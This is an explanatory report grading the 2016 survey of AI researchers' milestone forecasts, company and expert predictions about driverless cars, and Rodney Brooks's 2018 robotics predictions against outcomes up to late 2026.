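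## Which milestones did AI researchers in 2016 place too early, and which too late?

In 2016, Katja Grace and her colleagues asked AI researchers when machines would be able to do 32 narrow tasks. Most of the predicted dates have now passed. The respondents placed mathematics, coding and several language tasks too late, and laundry folding and some games too early. Their forecast for running, the other physical skill on the list, was almost exactly right.

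### What the respondents had to date

For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues contacted 1,634 authors from two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 of them (21 percent) responded in May and June 2016. Each respondent saw a random four of the 32 tasks, so every estimate comes from only 24 to 52 people.

AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the full wording. Respondents had to treat a task as "feasible" if one of the best-funded labs could do it within a year, whether or not any lab would choose to. This keeps commercial demand out of the forecasts but makes them harder to grade. A public demonstration proves that a task is feasible, but the lack of one is much weaker evidence that it isn't, because perhaps no leading lab has tried.

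Half the respondents estimated how many years it would take for a task to have a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of being feasible. The other half estimated the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. The dates below are the first group's median answers for a 50 percent chance, because both published gradings used them.

### Two gradings from 2023

Levermore (2023), of the think tank Rethink Priorities, graded the list in February 2023. He judged that AI had reached 10 of the 32 milestones, and thought the true number was probably between 7 and 15. The forecasts implied about 9. He also calculated a Brier score for the forecasts. He counted a milestone as a 90 percent forecast if the date by which respondents gave it a 90 percent chance fell within five and a half years of the survey, as a 50 percent forecast if only its 50 percent date did, and as a 10 percent forecast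 otherwise. He graded the milestones a year after that period ended to allow for the definition of "feasible".

The forecasts scored 0.21 under the rule and table of verdicts in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, though another copy of the post gives 0.19. The score would have been worse if all the forecast waits had been 1.5 times longer or shorter, so the respondents weren't generally too optimistic or too pessimistic.

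Levermore also shuffled the forecasts among the tasks once and got a worse score, 0.31. That result overstates the evidence that the respondents had some skill at predicting which tasks would come first, because it was unusually bad for a shuffle. The average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27, and roughly one shuffle in nine does at least as well as the real forecasts. Giving every task the same 30 percent chance would have scored about 0.215, almost the same as the respondents.

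The writer Scott Alexander graded the same forecasts a few months later in *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023). He counted six milestones that the respondents had placed too early and six too late, and called the forecasts' accuracy mind-boggling. He accepted all ten of Levermore's successes and added the high-school history essay, which Levermore had marked as not yet achieved. Alexander dated it to 2023, exactly the forecast year.

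The two also measured different things. Levermore scored probabilities at a single date, so a task that arrived five years ahead of its forecast simply counted as a success. Alexander compared years, which shows the direction of each error, but his count depends on how he treated small misses. By his own dates, five tasks were overdue and three more had arrived up to a year late, so eight forecasts were too early. He may have treated the small misses as correct and counted translation, due in 2023, as overdue.

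Their agreement isn't strong confirmation, since both graded the same answers at nearly the same time. But Levermore had already noticed that text generation and coding were ahead of the forecasts, while games and robotics were behind.

### The list after ten years

The table covers all 32 tasks as of December 2026. Dates up to mid-2023 are mostly Alexander's, and the later ones are judgement calls. A question mark means a reasonable grader could decide that the milestone hasn't been reached.

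| Domain | Task | Forecast year (wait) | Arrival | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2021 (5.5) | Open | at least +5 |
| Manipulation | Assemble any LEGO set | 2026 (10) | Open | at least 0 |
| Running | Beat the fastest people over 5 km on two legs | 2026 (10) | 2026 | 0 |
| Games | Win the World Series of Poker | 2019 (3) | 2019 | 0 |
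| Games | Beat the best people at Angry Birds | 2020 (4) | Open | at least +6 |
| Games | Beat the best StarCraft 2 players from video of the screen | 2021 (5) | Open | at least +5 |
| Games | Beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes' play | 2021 (5) | Open | at least +5 |
| Games | Beat the best Go players after only as many games as they have played | 2024 (8.5) | Open | at least +2 |
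| Games | Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 2026 (10) | 2020? | −6 |
| Games | Match a novice at a random computer game within 10 minutes | 2026 (10) | Open | at least 0 |
| Mathematics and coding | Learn to sort very long lists | 2021 (5) | 2022 | +1 |
| Mathematics and coding | Write Python code for simple algorithms | 2026 (10) | 2021 | −5 |
| Mathematics and coding | Work out the physical laws of a virtual world | 2026 (10) | 2025? | −1 |
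| Mathematics and coding | Match the best entrants in the Putnam competition | 2051 (35) | 2025 | −26 |
| Mathematics and coding | Routinely find and prove theorems fit for top journals | 2066 (50) | 2026? | −40 |
| Language | Answer simple factual questions using the web | 2021 (5) | 2022 | +1 |
| Language | Do telephone banking as well as a person | 2022 (6) | Open | at least +4 |
| Language | Translate as well as an untrained bilingual person | 2023 (7) | 2023 | 0 |
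| Language | Write a good high-school history essay | 2023 (7) | 2023 | 0 |
| Language | Answer open-ended factual questions using the web | 2026 (10) | 2022 | −4 |
| Language | Answer questions that have no settled answer | 2026 (10) | 2022 | −4 |
| Language | Transcribe accented speech in noise | 2026 (10) | 2022 | −4 |
| Language | Explain a machine's moves in any game it plays well | 2026 (10) | 2022? | −4 |
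| Language | Learn to translate speech from subtitled films | 2026 (10) | 2022? | −4 |
| Language | Read aloud like a voice actor | 2026 (10) | 2024? | −2 |
| Language | Translate a newly discovered language from one bilingual text | 2036 (20) | Open | Date still ahead |
| Language | Write a New York Times bestseller | 2046 (30) | Open | Date still ahead |
| Vision | Sort unfamiliar objects into classes | 2020 (4.5) | 2021 | +1 |
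| Vision | Recognise an object after seeing one picture of it | 2024 (8) | 2023? | −1 |
| Vision | Show a filmed scene from a new angle | 2026 (10) | 2021 | −5 |
| Music | Produce a song that passes for a particular artist's | 2026 (10) | 2025? | −1 |
| Music | Compose a song good enough for the US top forty | 2026 (10) | 2025? | −1 |

The researchers placed six milestones more than a year too early, four of them in games. They placed eleven more than a year too late, nine of them in language, mathematics or coding. Another eleven forecasts were right to within a year. The LEGO and random-game tasks were forecast for mid-2026, and two forecast dates are still in the future.

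These totals are skewed toward forecasts that were too late, because a forecast whose date is still in the future can only have been proved wrong by the milestone arriving early. The Putnam and theorem forecasts are examples, but their errors are large enough to matter anyway.

#### Mathematics and language

The Putnam is a math contest for North American undergraduates, so hard that most entrants score very few of the 120 points. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that one of its models had scored 118 on the 2024 exam, on which the best human score was 90. The respondents had expected this to take 35 years. It took about nine and a half, a horizon ratio of 0.27.

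It is less certain that the theorem milestone has been met, because a machine must also choose what to prove, and do so routinely. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's AI, Claude, but he guided its approach, and the problem dates from 1859, so Claude did not come up with it. If a strict grader does not yet count the milestone as met, the forecast might still turn out to be decades too late. The error would be smaller if choosing good problems proves much harder than solving them, but that is unlikely.

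The forecasting errors on language are smaller but more numerous. OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper, released in 2022, was trained on 680,000 hours of transcribed audio from the web. It copes well with accents and noise, which are harder than the telephone calls that speech recognition had mastered by 2016. Training on web audio is also fairly similar to learning from subtitled films, but Whisper was poor at many rare languages, so it is doubtful that it reached the subtitled-film milestone.

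Both graders accepted that ChatGPT could explain a machine's moves. This seems generous, because a language model can give a clear account of why a chess program moved its bishop without any information about the calculation behind the move. But the respondents had to predict when machines could give an explanation that would satisfy a layman, and a false explanation might do that.

It is also doubtful that the milestone for reading aloud has been met. In 2024 Microsoft researchers reported that their system's imitations of voices scored as well as real recordings on standard tests, but those tests used short sentences and didn't rely on experts in voice acting. The milestone for translating an unknown language is closer to being met. Google reported in 2024 that its Gemini model had learned some Kalamang, which has fewer than 200 speakers, from a grammar book, a word list and a few hundred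 example sentences. It did about as well as a person with the same materials, but the milestone requires matching a team of experts using a single bilingual text.

Telephone banking is the main exception among the language tasks, because the forecast placed it too early. In 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia cut 45 call-centre jobs after introducing a voice bot, then reversed the decision when it found it still needed the staff. A better system may exist by now, but even if one arrived in 2026, the forecast was off by about four years.

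#### Games

Four of the seven game tasks limit how a machine may learn or what it may see. DeepMind's AlphaStar ranked above 99.8 percent of active StarCraft 2 players in 2019, but it received data from the game instead of watching the screen, and it did not reliably beat the best players. In 2021 a program called EfficientZero matched typical human scores on a set of Atari games after two hours of play, but the task's limit was 20 minutes. Go programs had beaten the best players by 2017 after millions of practice games, but nobody seems to have done it within the task's limit of about 50,000.

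The respondents mostly misjudged how soon machines would learn from little experience, rather than how soon they would play well. Their errors on the four limited tasks aren't independent, because a single advance in fast learning could have achieved several of those tasks.

Angry Birds has no such limit. Players use a catapult to knock down towers of blocks, and researchers have held an annual contest for programs since 2012. People still played better in mid-2023, and no leading lab is known to have made a serious attempt since. A lab that could produce a Putnam-winning model could perhaps solve Angry Birds within a year if it tried. The milestone may therefore have been feasible for some time under the survey's definition, and the apparent six-year error could be much smaller. The same applies to StarCraft, which DeepMind largely stopped working on after 2019.

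The verdict on the Atari milestone depends on what "all Atari games" means. In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 outscored the human benchmark on all 57 games of the standard test. Both graders still marked the milestone as unmet, which is reasonable if the phrase means the hundreds of games that exist. But most AI researchers in 2016 would probably have thought of the standard test, and on that reading the forecast was six years too late.

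#### Running and handling objects

In 2016, the median forecast for a robot to beat the best human runners over 5 km was ten years, which was about right. In April 2026 a humanoid robot from the Chinese company Honor ran a half-marathon through Beijing in 50 minutes 26 seconds, averaging just under 12 minutes per 5 km. The men's road record for a single 5 km race is 12 minutes 49 seconds. The robot ran on a separate track from the human entrants, so a strict grader might want a direct race, but there is little doubt that the robot would win.

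The researchers placed laundry folding too early. In late 2024 the company Physical Intelligence showed a robot taking clothes out of a dryer and folding them, but much more slowly than a shop worker would. No robot is known to have matched a worker's speed on ordinary mixed clothes, so the wait is now at least 1.9 times as long as forecast. Robots have assembled simple structures from LEGO bricks, but these are much simpler than any boxed set with its gears, axles and tiny decorative parts.

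The respondents expected robots to fold laundry four and a half years before they outran people, but robots outran people first. A runner repeats much the same movement on a fairly predictable surface, while every crumpled shirt is different and changes shape when the robot touches it. Combining the two to say that "physical skills" came a few years late would therefore be misleading. However, one clear error about laundry and one LEGO forecast that has only just come due are very little evidence about manipulation in general.

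#### Did they know which tasks would come first?

The respondents who gave probabilities directly estimated each milestone's chance of being reached by mid-2026, so their forecasts don't need the rounding that Levermore had to do. Their median answers add up to an expected total of about 13 milestones. AI has clearly reached 13, or 22 if all the doubtful cases count. The strict count matches the forecast, but the respondents were poor at predicting which milestones AI would reach. They gave an average chance of 45 percent to the 13 it has clearly reached and 41 percent to the 10 it has not.

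If the doubtful cases count as failures, the researchers' Brier score is about 0.25, no better than giving every milestone a 50 percent chance. If they count as successes, the score is worse still, at 0.34. The modest skill Levermore found in how the researchers ordered the milestones has therefore almost disappeared, mainly because AI reached the mathematics and essay milestones, which they had given low probabilities, but not the Angry Birds milestone, which they had given 90 percent.

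The respondents who named years also look overconfident. They were at least 90 percent sure that nine of the tasks would be feasible by mid-2026. Four are feasible, but laundry, telephone banking, Angry Birds, StarCraft and the 20-minute Atari task have not yet been shown to be. Alexander counted only one such failure in 2023, because most of the dates given with 90 percent confidence had not yet passed.

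### How the wording moved the answers

Forecasts were often inconsistent between people asked for the year in which a milestone would have a 50 percent chance and people asked for its chance within ten years. For the history essay, those who named years gave even odds within seven years, while those who gave probabilities put the chance within ten years at only 25 percent. The essay forecast that impressed Alexander was therefore accurate in the first version of the question and much too pessimistic in the second.

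For laundry, the people who named years were 90 percent sure of success within ten years, while those who gave probabilities put it at 55 percent and did better. Neither wording is generally more accurate, because asking for probabilities tends to make people more cautious, which helps only on tasks that turn out to be hard.

AI Impacts reports that people consistently expected later dates when asked for probabilities rather than dates. Levermore checked ten of the tasks and found this pattern in only five. Three gave the same result in both versions of the question, and two showed the reverse. The overall effect was still large. Grace (2017) notes that the median respondent thought either 16 or 28 of the 32 tasks were more likely than not to be achieved within ten years, depending on the version.

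Combining the two groups also changes some conclusions. Grace and colleagues fitted a probability curve to each person's three answers, averaged the curves and took the year at which the average reached 50 percent. For Go with limited practice, this gave 17.6 years instead of 8.5, so the forecast listed as overdue in the table would not come due until early 2034.

Forecasts differed even more depending on whether the question was about tasks or occupations. Some respondents forecast high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others forecast when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. In 2016 the combined answers gave a 50 percent chance of HLMI by 2061 and of machines being able to do every occupation by 2138.

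*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that the gap persisted in later surveys. In the 2023 survey, the forecast dates were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. This gap makes little sense, because occupations consist of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it is hard to see which job they couldn't do.

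The researchers don't know why the forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and for the automation of all occupations were 69 years apart. Before the question on all occupations, respondents had to estimate when the jobs of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then name a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular difficult jobs may have made full automation seem more remote. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, but this probably can't explain such a large gap.

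Forecasts of HLMI also depended on whether the survey asked for years or probabilities. In 2023, respondents asked for years expected even odds of HLMI in 17 years, while the answers of those asked for probabilities implied 34 years. A future grader could therefore find AI researchers too optimistic, too pessimistic or about right, depending on which version of the question they used.

### Did the later surveys correct the errors?

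Grace's team repeated the survey in summer 2022 with 738 respondents. According to Alexander, only 45 of them had taken part in 2016, so changes in the answers mostly reflect shifts in opinion across the field rather than individuals learning from their mistakes.

| Task | 2016 forecast | 2022 forecast | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishable theorems | 2066 | 2037 | 2026? |
| Putnam competition | 2051 | 2027 | 2025 |
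| Bestseller | 2046 | 2032 | Open |
| 5 km race | 2026 | 2032 | 2026 |
| Laundry | 2021 | 2027 | Open |
| Any LEGO set | 2026 | 2027 | Open |
| Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | Open |
| StarCraft from video | 2021 | 2025 | Open |
| Poker | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |

The mathematics forecasts improved greatly. The Putnam date moved 24 years earlier and was only two years too late. The theorem date moved 29 years earlier but was probably still too pessimistic. For the race, the respondents replaced an accurate forecast with one that was six years too late. They pushed Angry Birds and StarCraft back by about four years each, and both forecasts were wrong again.

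Of the 32 median dates, 27 moved later between 2016 and 2022. For laundry, this was a sensible response to slow progress. But respondents also gave later dates for tasks that AI had already done. The program Pluribus beat leading poker professionals in 2019, and in 2022 the median respondent expected machines to reach that level in 2027.

Respondents may have assumed that no survey would include a task that a machine could already do. Alexander tests this explanation with five tasks that ChatGPT achieved about three months after the survey closed. The assumption would not explain forecasts for tasks that machines could not yet do, but the median forecasts for these five were still between four and ten years. He suggests that many respondents chose a wait that sounded right for a moderately difficult task, whatever the year. "About six years" happened to be a good answer for several language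 tasks in 2016, but it was too long by 2022.

In the six years between the surveys, the median date moved only three years later, so the expected wait shortened by about three years.

The 2023 survey took place in October, almost a year after ChatGPT appeared, and had 2,778 respondents from six publication venues instead of two. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues found that 21 of the 32 task dates had moved earlier since 2022 and 11 later, for an average shift of one year earlier. The HLMI date moved 13 years earlier, so forecasts for machines in general changed much more than those for particular tasks. Of the 18 tasks they compared with the 2016 results, 15 still had later dates.

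Researchers surveyed in 2023 moved the expected date of an AI-written bestseller several years earlier, but did not clearly change the date for publishable theorems. They expected the bestseller about 20 years before the theorems. AI has since proved theorems that mathematicians had tried to prove for generations, while no machine-written novel is known to have reached the New York Times bestseller list.

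## How have forecasts of driverless cars and capable robots turned out?

In 2016, AI researchers forecast when machines would be able to do 32 tasks, but driving was not one of them. Most of the well-known forecasts about driverless cars came from companies that were building them, and nearly all of those were too early. The size of the error depends on what counts as the arrival of driverless cars, and most of the forecasts fit one of three standards.

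The loosest standard for the arrival of driverless cars is that anyone can take a taxi with nobody in the driver's seat in part of one city. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, met that standard in the suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020. A stricter standard is service in many cities, say ten. Waymo said in July 2026 that anyone with its app could hail a car in more than ten cities. The strictest standard is a car that can drive anywhere a person can, in any weather, and no company offers that.

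### What companies and forecasters expected

| Forecast | Made | Date | Standard | Outcome | Signed error | Horizon ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin of Google: ordinary people will ride in driverless cars | 2012 | 2017 | First service | 2020 | +3 | 1.6 |
| General Motors: its own driverless taxis in dense cities | 2017 | 2019 | First service | 2022 | +3 | 2.5 |
| Ford: large numbers of taxis without steering wheels | 2016 | 2021 | Many cities | Open | at least +5 | at least 2 |
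| Lyft: driverless cars will provide most of its rides | 2016 | 2021 | Many cities | Open | at least +5 | at least 2 |
| Elon Musk of Tesla: a million working robotaxis | 2019 | 2020 | Many cities | Open | at least +6 | at least 7 |
| Nissan: several self-driving models on sale | 2013 | 2020 | Anywhere | Open | at least +6 | at least 1.9 |
| Musk: owners can summon a car from across the country | 2016 | 2018 | Anywhere | Open | at least +8 | at least 5 |

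The ratios use whole years, so they are rough for the shortest forecasts. All seven forecasts were too early, but famous forecasts tend to be the boldest, and executives who needed investors had a reason to name early dates. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Rodney Brooks (2026) lists twenty forecasts that executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and he counted none as fulfilled. Brooks doesn't accept Waymo's service as truly driverless, so a more lenient grader might count one or two as fulfilled.

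Whether Musk's 2019 forecast came true depends on its wording. In *AGI Has Been Delayed*, Brooks quotes a report that Tesla would have a million cars with self-driving hardware on the road the next year. By the end of 2020, Tesla had sold roughly that many cars with suitable or upgradable computers. But Musk had also promised a million robotaxis, and none of those cars could operate as a robotaxi.

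Some engineers were more careful. Chris Urmson, who led Google's project, said in 2016 that people had heard driverless cars were three years away or thirty, and that both were partly true. He expected them to appear first where the weather was good and the roads were easy. Waymo opened its first public service four and a half years later in the Arizona desert, so Urmson's forecast was one of the best of the period, though its range was very wide.

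Forecasting firms often made forecasts that were hard to get wrong. In 2016 the consultancy McKinsey said that up to 15 percent of new cars sold in 2030 could be fully autonomous, which will be true even if the share is zero. BI Intelligence, a market research service, forecast in 2015 that ten million self-driving cars would be on the road by 2020. It counted any car that could steer, brake and accelerate with limited help from the driver, and by that definition the forecast was probably about right.

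In 2017 the think tank RethinkX made the much bolder forecast that driverless electric taxis would provide 95 percent of American passenger miles by 2030. This will almost certainly fail, since Waymo provides roughly one in ten thousand American trips in late 2026. The AI researchers surveyed in 2016 gave even odds that machines would do a truck driver's job better and more cheaply than people by 2027. Aurora began running driverless trucks between Dallas and Houston in 2025, but driving a single motorway route is much easier than doing the whole job, so the researchers' date will probably also be too early.

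### Waymo in late 2026

Waymo gives more than half a million rides a week, according to Sataua (2026) in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. That is far more than in 2023, but less than a simple extrapolation implied. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reported that weekly rides had risen from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, and suggested that they could reach a million by early 2026. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) put them at about 450,000 in late 2025, so growth appears to have slowed considerably since then. In China, Baidu's Apollo Go gave about 11 million driverless rides in 2025.

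*Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars operate in 13 American areas and used freeways in five of them until November. On 5 November, three cars drove into an active construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco. In another incident, a car tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. California called the freeway service an "imminent hazard" and banned it on 11 November, and Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides nationwide. Waymo had also stopped these rides in May because cars had entered construction zones, and had resumed them only in late July. Waymo says the latest incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

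Waymo's safety record on ordinary streets is very good. The company reports that over 270 million miles to the end of June 2026, its cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, and 95 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries. It estimates the difference at 841 injury crashes, which implies about 185 for its cars and about 1,025 for human drivers. The gap is especially large at intersections, where Stanford HAI found 8 injury crashes between vehicles in data to September 2025, against an expected 198 for human drivers.

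These are the company's own calculations, and they compare Waymo's cars with human drivers on surface streets, so they don't show whether the cars are safe on freeways. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' objection that the cars drive only on city roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that the software changes constantly, so older miles may have been driven by a different system. Deaths are also too rare for a firm comparison. American drivers have a little over one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so only about three would be expected over the whole distance. These limits don't make it likely that Waymo is more dangerous than a human driver on city streets, because the difference in injury crashes is so large.

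### Brooks's predictions of 1 January 2018

Brooks, a roboticist who spent decades at MIT and co-founded the Roomba maker iRobot, published a list of predictions on 1 January 2018 and promised to grade them every year until 2050. In *My Dated Predictions*, Brooks (2018) argued that people underestimate how long a new technology takes to spread after its first demonstration. He was reacting to claims that truck-driving jobs would soon disappear and roads would soon be safe, as he recalls in *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01* (Brooks, 2022).

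Most of the predictions have the form "no earlier than" a certain year. "No earlier than 2028" is correct if the event happens in 2028, in 2060 or never, and wrong only if it happens before 2028. If $F(Y)$ is the probability that the event happens before year $Y$, then

$$P(\text{prediction is correct}) = 1 - F(Y)$$

Brooks's dates can't be compared directly with the median dates in surveys, because a prediction of "no earlier than 2028" is right however late a robot arrives. A forecaster who thinks the robot has a 5 percent chance of arriving before 2028 and even odds of arriving by 2045 can make that prediction and expect to be right 95 percent of the time. A latest date would remove this advantage, but only one of the 18 predictions in Brooks's list on cars has one. Publishing the dates still took some courage in 2018, when General Motors was promising driverless taxis for 2019.

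In mid-2026, Brooks (2026), in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, graded several of them ahead of time.

| Prediction | No earlier than | Brooks's view in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Correct |
| Robot that gives elderly people several kinds of physical help | 2028 | Correct, and still far off |
| Robot that carries a parcel from a vehicle to inside the front door | 2025 in a lab, 2028 in use | Correct, with no plausible demonstration yet |
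| Robot that can get around almost any US home | 2026 in a lab, 2030 as an expensive product, 2035 as an affordable one | No lab demonstration yet |

For taxis, he relaxed his own rule and accepted services with remote helpers, but not cars with a safety driver in front. He expected Waymo to reach ten cities in 2026, so it would need to expand fivefold in 2027 to reach 50. Even from the 13 areas it had by November, it would need to grow almost fourfold, so his verdict will probably hold.

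His verdicts on robots are also reasonable, though slightly too sweeping. For elderly care, he wanted a robot that could help someone out of bed, wash them and help them use the toilet, and he says nobody has reliably demonstrated even one of these tasks. For delivery, he says there has been no plausible demonstration. In 2025, however, the Swiss company Rivr began a small trial in Austin with a four-legged robot on wheels that carried parcels from a van to people's doorsteps while an employee followed it. This was a partial demonstration, since his prediction also required the robot to open the door and put the parcel inside, which Rivr's robot didn't do.

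#### Too optimistic about robots, too pessimistic about driving

Brooks concludes that he was "a little too optimistic" overall. He had expected more progress on home robots and parcel delivery by now, and he had thought governments would fund basic research on care robots as populations aged. The only deadline in his predictions about cars also looks doubtful. He predicted that a major city would ban human drivers from a sizeable area by 2031, but he now says hardly any city has even considered it.

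His forecasts about driverless cars look worse if his criteria are applied more leniently. In 2018 he wrote that a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points, even in a limited part of a major city, would come no earlier than 2032. He admits that Waymo had a service in San Francisco by 2024 that "looks and feels like this". If it counts, he was at least eight years too pessimistic. This is a worse error than it would be for a median forecast, because 2032 was meant to be a date before which he was confident no such service would arrive.

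Two of his other dates may have been too late. He predicted that the first restricted driverless taxi service in a major city would come no earlier than 2021. Waymo's service in the Phoenix suburbs beat that date by about three months, if suburbs count as part of a major city. He also predicted that driverless delivery vehicles would operate in a small part of a major city no earlier than 2023, but Nuro began delivering pizzas in part of Houston in April 2021, using small vehicles with nobody aboard. No robot has come close to beating his dates for home robots, care robots or robot hands.

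He also became more pessimistic, writing in January 2023 that things would go "even slower than I thought five years ago" (quoted by Slashdot). Waymo's weekly rides then grew 25-fold between May 2023 and May 2025. So the best-known sceptic's predicted dates for driverless cars were partly too late, although the executives' dates were too early.

### Do remote helpers disqualify a driverless car?

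Brooks doesn't count the San Francisco service as a miss, because people still help the cars. He describes customer agents who talk to passengers, remote staff who direct cars that can't proceed on their own, and gig workers who are paid around $20 to fix small problems, such as a door that a passenger left open. Level 4, the industry's term for a car that drives itself within a set area, is supposed to mean that no person ever needs to take over. Reimer similarly calls the cars highly automated but not autonomous.

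Brooks's best evidence is a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. Waymo's cars can treat a dark traffic light as a stop sign, but they sometimes asked a person to confirm that this was safe, which a human taxi driver would not have needed to do. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the requests came in faster than staff could answer them. Cars blocked intersections, and Waymo suspended the service.

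The obvious reply is that passengers still get a trip with no driver. In *2026 Predictions Scorecard*, a discussion started by calvinfo, one reader accused Brooks of "rules lawyering" and pointed out that Waymo's test cars drove about 10,000 miles per disengagement in 2024. This figure is weak evidence because it measures how often safety drivers took over in tests, not how often cars needed remote advice. Brooks says cars are believed to need such advice every few miles, but Waymo doesn't publish the rate.

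In February 2026 Waymo told a US senator that about 70 remote helpers were on duty at any time for about 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43 cars. The helpers advise the cars but don't steer them. Ordinary taxis need one driver each, so Waymo has removed most of the driving work, though it also employs cleaners, mechanics and people to plug in the cars.

Remote help was also publicly known by 2018. Nissan had presented a system of remote human helpers in January 2017, and California was about to require a communication link with a remote operator for driverless tests. Brooks didn't mention remote help in his written prediction, so he added this condition later. It seems fairer to count his 2032 date as a miss. But he is right that a car that needs advice at a dark traffic light can't yet drive anywhere a person can, and forecasts of that stricter kind have not yet come true.

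### His forecasts about deep learning and conversation

Brooks also predicted that by 2020 the popular press would carry stories that the era of deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, was over. This was roughly true, since *MIT Technology Review* suggested in January 2019 that the era might be ending. The press was wrong, however, and a forecast about what journalists will write can come true even if their claims about machines are false.

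Rodney Brooks predicted that the "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and that someone would already have published its main idea. In his scorecard, he counts this as correct because language models became famous in 2023 and the paper behind them dates from 2017. He did predict the timing of a major advance well, but language models are themselves deep neural networks, as he explains in the same scorecard, so the advance did not go beyond deep learning as he had predicted.

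Brooks's forecast about conversation was more accurate than he thinks. In 2018 he predicted an agent that remembers long-term context and doesn't fall into obvious repeated patterns, with a lab demonstration no earlier than 2023 and deployed systems in 2025. In 2026 he called this too optimistic, on the grounds that language models have no real memory beyond their input text. But by 2025 ChatGPT could draw on a user's earlier conversations, and hundreds of millions of people were using it. Its memory is still much cruder than a person's, so a strict grader could agree with Brooks, but most users would probably say that the agent he predicted existed by 2025.

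His general pessimism was less accurate. In January 2024, after California had taken the robotaxis of General Motors' subsidiary Cruise off the streets, he warned that another AI winter, a collapse in funding and interest, might be "just around the corner". The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) presented this as a useful correction to the hype. Almost three years later, no such collapse has happened.

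### What robots can do in a home

Videos of household robots are poor evidence of what they can do, because a company can choose the best of many attempts, arrange the room in advance or have a person control the robot remotely. In 2019 OpenAI released a video of a robot hand solving a Rubik's cube. In the company's own tests, the hand succeeded 60 percent of the time on easier scrambles and 20 percent on the hardest. Repeated trials like these are much more informative, but companies publish them less often than videos.

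Stanford HAI reports results from two standard tests of robot skills. In RLBench, a simulated arm does 18 short tasks, such as stacking objects, after seeing 100 demonstrations of each. The best success rate rose from about 48 percent in 2022 to 89.4 percent. BEHAVIOR-1K uses chores that people said they wanted robots to do, which involve moving around a house and completing many steps. In its 2025 contest, the best team fully completed 12.4 percent of the tasks and about 26 percent of the goals within them.

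The 12 percent also comes from a simulation, although Stanford HAI's summary describes it as success on "real household tasks". The test doesn't measure how often a physical robot would fail in a real kitchen.

Task length could explain much of the gap between the two scores. If a robot completes each step with probability $p$ and must complete $n$ steps in a row, its chance of finishing is $p^n$. At 89.4 percent per step, it has about a 12 percent chance of completing 19 steps. The tests differ in other ways, so this is only an illustration, but it shows why a robot that looks competent in a short video may be useless for cleaning a kitchen.

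Trials in real homes give results in between. In 2024 researchers at New York University put a wheeled robot with one arm into ten homes and had it pick up objects and drop them elsewhere. It succeeded 58.5 percent of the time, and about 82 percent when there was less clutter. This is an older result on a simple task, and newer systems are better. In November 2025 Physical Intelligence reported that one of its robots had made espresso drinks for 13 hours. That is good evidence of endurance, but the robot used only one machine, which it had practised on.

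Humanoid robots have done some repetitive factory work. Figure AI's robot spent 11 months at a BMW plant and loaded more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours, or about one part every 50 seconds, according to Stanford HAI. These totals don't measure how often people had to step in, and factory robots have long done well at tasks like loading similar parts in the same place. The Norwegian company 1X opened a waiting list for a $20,000 home humanoid. Brooks notes that companies' current plans for such robots rely on a person controlling them remotely.

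#### Hands

Brooks predicted in 2018 that dexterous robot hands would become generally available between 2030 and 2040. The prediction would be wrong if they arrived either earlier or later, which makes it one of his most useful. He says the hands in wide use have barely improved in 40 years. The progress has been in suction grippers, which now pick packaged goods out of jumbled piles much better than any robot with fingers. Suction avoids most of the problem of touch because the cup bends to fit the object and the vacuum holds it.

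People use their hands in ways that few robots can copy, such as feeling for keys at the bottom of a bag, holding several small things in one hand while moving one of them, or steadying a heavy box against a hip. Brooks thinks companies are collecting the wrong data because they train robots mainly on video, which leaves out force and touch. Stanford HAI puts more weight on the amount of data, since language models learned from billions of pages, while somebody has to record every robot example with a real machine or a detailed simulation. If Brooks is right, more video won't help much until robot hands have better sensors, but if the problem is mainly quantity, dexterity could improve quickly once enough robots are at work.

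Brooks now expects usable robot hands to remain "pathetic" compared with human ones beyond 2036. He has built humanoids since 1992 and sold factories thousands of robots with humanlike arms, so he knows the problem well. But he also runs a company that makes wheeled warehouse robots, and he was too pessimistic about driving. His view deserves more weight on hands than on software, where progress since 2018 has surprised him.

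### Reliability, cost or regulation?

Rare situations caused most of the long delay in driverless cars. A car can handle an ordinary street and still fail when it meets something unusual, such as a delivery truck parked on a steep hill with a pallet sticking out behind it. Brooks watched a Waymo try three times to squeeze past such a truck outside his house, until he blocked its way on foot. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes the same problem on a larger scale, as cars in each new city meet situations nobody prepared them for.

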